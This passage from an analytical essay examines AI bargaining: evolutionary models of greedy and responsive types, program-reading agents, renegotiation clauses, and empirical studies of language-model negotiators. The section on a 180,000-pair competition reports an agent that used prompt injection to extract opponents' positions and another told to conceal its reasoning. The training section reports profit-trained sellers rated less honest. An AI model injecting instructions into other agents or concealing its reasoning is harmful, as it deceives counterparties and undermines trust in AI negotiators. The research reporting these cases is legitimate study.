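| Greedy demand | Refusers never accept | Demand averages 0.3 against refusers | Demand averages 0.48 against refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 4% |

An agent that accepts almost as often as the rule allows therefore depends on nearly everyone else following the rule too.

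Responsive types also become more common relative to refusers while greedy agents are present. When greedy agents demand 0.6, a responsive type gets 0.4 from each of them, while a refuser averages 0.4q. The gap is smaller when refusers accept more often, but the greedy agents then survive longer. In a population that starts with 1 per cent greedy agents and few responsive types, by the time the greedy agents die out, the ratio of responsive types to refusers has risen by about 0.8 per cent if refusers never accept, 1 per cent if they accept half the time, and almost 4 per cent if they accept 80 per cent of the time.

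Refusers also compete with each other. One that accepts 80 per cent of greedy demands earns more from them than one that accepts 50 per cent, so each failed invasion raises the population's average acceptance rate a little. Once that rate passes 5/6, demanding 0.6 earns more on average than demanding 0.5.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what a rational agent should do, so none of this refutes it. Such an agent wouldn't drop the rule just because softer agents earned more. But if people copy whichever agents earn most, the rule's payoffs won't be high enough to keep it in use.

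Refusing greedy demands deters only opponents who consider what their demands will earn. An agent already committed to demanding 0.6 of the total won't ask for less, so refusing it just loses the deal. In a population, refusal can still work by reducing what greedy agents earn, so that fewer others imitate them.

### Programs that read other programs

Agents may have more options than making a fixed demand or conceding. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), each agent bargains through a program that can respond to the other agent's program. The program determines what the agent demands and what it does if the talks fail.

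Before bargaining starts, agents can commit to a program or only to limits on it. For example, an agent might hand control to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, and leave the exact demand open. Agents can also open or close channels through which they learn about each other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing better ways to commit. This phase ends when each agent knows which program the other has chosen.

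DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact, so reputation has no effect. The model leaves out AI developers' choices. It doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, since they may choose their programs while uncertain about each other.

AI agents may even prefer to stay uncertain about each other's programs. An agent that looks at its opponent's program before choosing its own can avoid a clash, but if the opponent can tell that the agent looked, it has a reason to demand more. Poulsen and Roos found that human players asked for more when they knew that their opponent would look at their demand first.

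One of DiGiovanni's example programs demands everything if it can prove that the opponent would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. If two copies of it split equally, the program earns 0.6 in a population of 80 per cent fair and 20 per cent responsive types, while everyone else earns 0.5. An obstinate agent that demanded 0.8 would earn only 0.16. As the program spreads, responsive types die out because they earn nothing against it, which leaves nobody for greedy types to exploit.

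A newcomer that is ruthless towards agents that give in could also break up the mixture in which 60 per cent demand 0.8 and 40 per cent are responsive, because it earns 0.4 while the incumbents earn 0.32. It would thus bring back the equal split that Ellingsen's greedy types eliminate.

This depends on agents reading each other's programs correctly, and two copies would still clash if they disagreed about what counts as half. Other programs could also exploit this one. DiGiovanni doesn't analyse which programs would survive.

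### Renegotiation clauses

Programs could also include instructions for what to do if their demands clash. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes one version. The programs first work out what would happen without renegotiation. If the result is a clash, each side lists the outcomes it would accept instead. If the lists overlap, the programs choose a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both sides.

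Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. The worst division for either country gives it nothing, which is still better than war. The clauses guarantee that neither country does worse than getting nothing, whatever the two originally demanded. Each has a reason to adopt a clause because it takes effect only when their demands clash, and then it leaves both at least as well off as they would be without it. The argument requires that both sides know all the payoffs, choose their programs independently, and can trust each other's programs. Each must also believe that adding a clause won't make the other bargain harder.

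The clauses can't safely guarantee an equal split after every clash, because an opponent could then demand more than half first and fall back on half if that failed.

In the plain demand game, the guarantee adds nothing, because a failed deal already gives both sides zero. The clauses help when conflict is worse than giving in completely.

The argument also takes the agents' demands as given, although selection could change them. Suppose some agents greedily demand 0.8 of a surplus of 1, the rest are responsive, and a clash between two greedy agents costs each of them 0.5. The proportion of greedy agents settles at 30 per cent, and the average payoff is 0.41. If clauses reduce the loss from a clash to zero, the proportion of greedy agents doubles to 60 per cent and the average payoff falls to 0.32, because clashes become four times as common and this outweighs the smaller loss from each.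 Clauses might still be worth having if a single war could be catastrophic.

### Whether current models hold out or concede

Language models vary a great deal in what they will accept. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to play the ultimatum game with stakes from $10 to $10,000. As responders, the models stated the smallest share they would take. As proposers, they chose how much to offer:

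| Model | Smallest acceptable share | Share offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 | 12% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 62% |

As a responder, GPT-5 mini is close to a pure responsive type. Mistral's acceptance threshold is close to half, but it offers 62 per cent, which no fair type would do. If all six models were equally common and held to their average thresholds, a proposer who kept 83 per cent would reach a deal with four of them and average 0.55, more than an equal split would earn.

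However, the averages obscure differences between models and settings. The smaller Llama model insisted on at least half, except when it played on its own behalf against another AI. Araujo and Uhlig recorded what models said they would accept, which may differ from what they would do in a long negotiation.

Older language models mostly bargained softly. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. They compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a conventional program that estimated the other players' valuations and used them to choose its offers. The language models made cautious, generous offers that were rarely rejected. The conventional program asked for more and was often rejected, yet its groups gained the most overall. Each group contained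 only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how much the conventional program would have earned from the language models.

Firmness can also depend on the role. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured rigidity in a price negotiation. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller.

The models that Liang and Xu tested reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of 9,840 negotiations. The weakest accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of cases, and the strongest never did. Most of the difference in how they divided the surplus came from how patient each agent was instructed to be, which Liang and Xu told both sides. An owner could therefore instruct an agent to bargain as though delay were less harmful than it really is, much as Heifetz and Segev's sellers overvalue what they own.

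The best setting varied with the model and the role, so more patience wasn't always better. The toughness models suggest that both sides would exaggerate if they gained from it, and that some deals would be lost or delayed as a result. Negotiations in this experiment already took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay used up between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible surplus.

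### A competition between 180,000 pairs

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated with each other 180,098 times, sometimes only over a price and sometimes over several terms of a lease or a job. A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

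Warm agents reached more deals but earned fewer points from them. Dominant agents got better terms but reached agreement less often. In negotiations about price alone, dominant agents claimed more on average, even counting negotiations that ended without a deal.

If people copied agents for their results in price negotiations, dominance would therefore probably spread at first. Whether it kept spreading would depend on how dominant agents did against each other. Vaccaro and colleagues' main analysis doesn't show this, because it relates each agent's results to its own warmth and dominance but not to its opponent's. The evolutionary models would predict more failed deals as dominant agents met each other more often. But a dominant agent can still compromise, unlike an obstinate type, so it might avoid some of these failures. The competition also ranked agents partly on how satisfied their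 opponents were, which gave designers a reason to write warmer instructions than they would for profit alone.

Some agents tried to uncover their opponents' information or conceal their own. One of the best at claiming value used prompt injection, which means inserting text into a message that the opposing model treats as an instruction. This got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, but it also put the agent in the bottom 12 per cent for opponents' satisfaction. The agent that earned the most points in negotiations over several issues had instructions to conceal its reasoning.

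### Training on bargaining payoff

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a model directly for profit. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate over cheap goods such as rice or soap. In each round, both send a message and a price offer at the same time. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never agree, both get nothing. The buyer always values the goods more than the seller does, so there is a surplus to share.

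Miceli-Barone and colleagues began with five untrained models, which made a deal at least 97.5 per cent of the time. When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side did better. Uninformed buyers got between 58 and 70 per cent of the surplus, and uninformed sellers between 62 and 68. Standard theory predicts the reverse. The researchers suggest that uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and informed agents moved towards those prices. The result recalls Schelling's bargainer who can't receive mail, although here an ambitious opening price may have mattered more than any commitment.

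The training used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it with its share of the surplus. Buyers trained against an unchanged seller pushed prices down by about 45 per cent of the surplus with each of two training methods. Sellers trained against an unchanged buyer pushed prices up by 35 per cent of the surplus with one method and 47 per cent with the other. After the 47 per cent rise, the average price was higher than the goods were worth to the buyer, so buyers lost money on the deals they accepted.

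A single model then learned both roles by playing against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour under most conditions, and the agents made fewer deals than before. Together, buyer and seller lost up to 14 per cent of the available surplus compared with the untrained model. When neither side knew the other's limit, a language model acting as judge also rated the trained sellers as less honest. The sellers' offers became extreme, though their messages stayed bland.

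Training one side resembles sending greedy newcomers into a population that gives way and never changes. In the evolutionary models, greed would also succeed there. It would do worse later, when greedy agents met each other or players started copying agents that refuse, but neither could happen in this experiment.

When the model learned both roles, its opponent did change, but there were no separate types whose shares could rise or fall. The models with separate buyers and sellers allow a lasting division in the seller's favour, but every pair still reaches a deal, so these models can account for the higher prices but not for the lost deals.

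The training also rewarded success differently from the replicator dynamics. It ran each scenario 16 times, ranked the results and reinforced the behaviour behind the higher-ranked ones, however small their lead. Suppose a demand for 0.6 succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while a demand for 0.5 always succeeds. The replicator dynamics would favour the demand for 0.5, because the higher demand averages only 0.36. Ranking would favour the higher demand, because it does better in 60 per cent of comparisons. Some of the trained model's aggression may therefore have come from the use of ranking.
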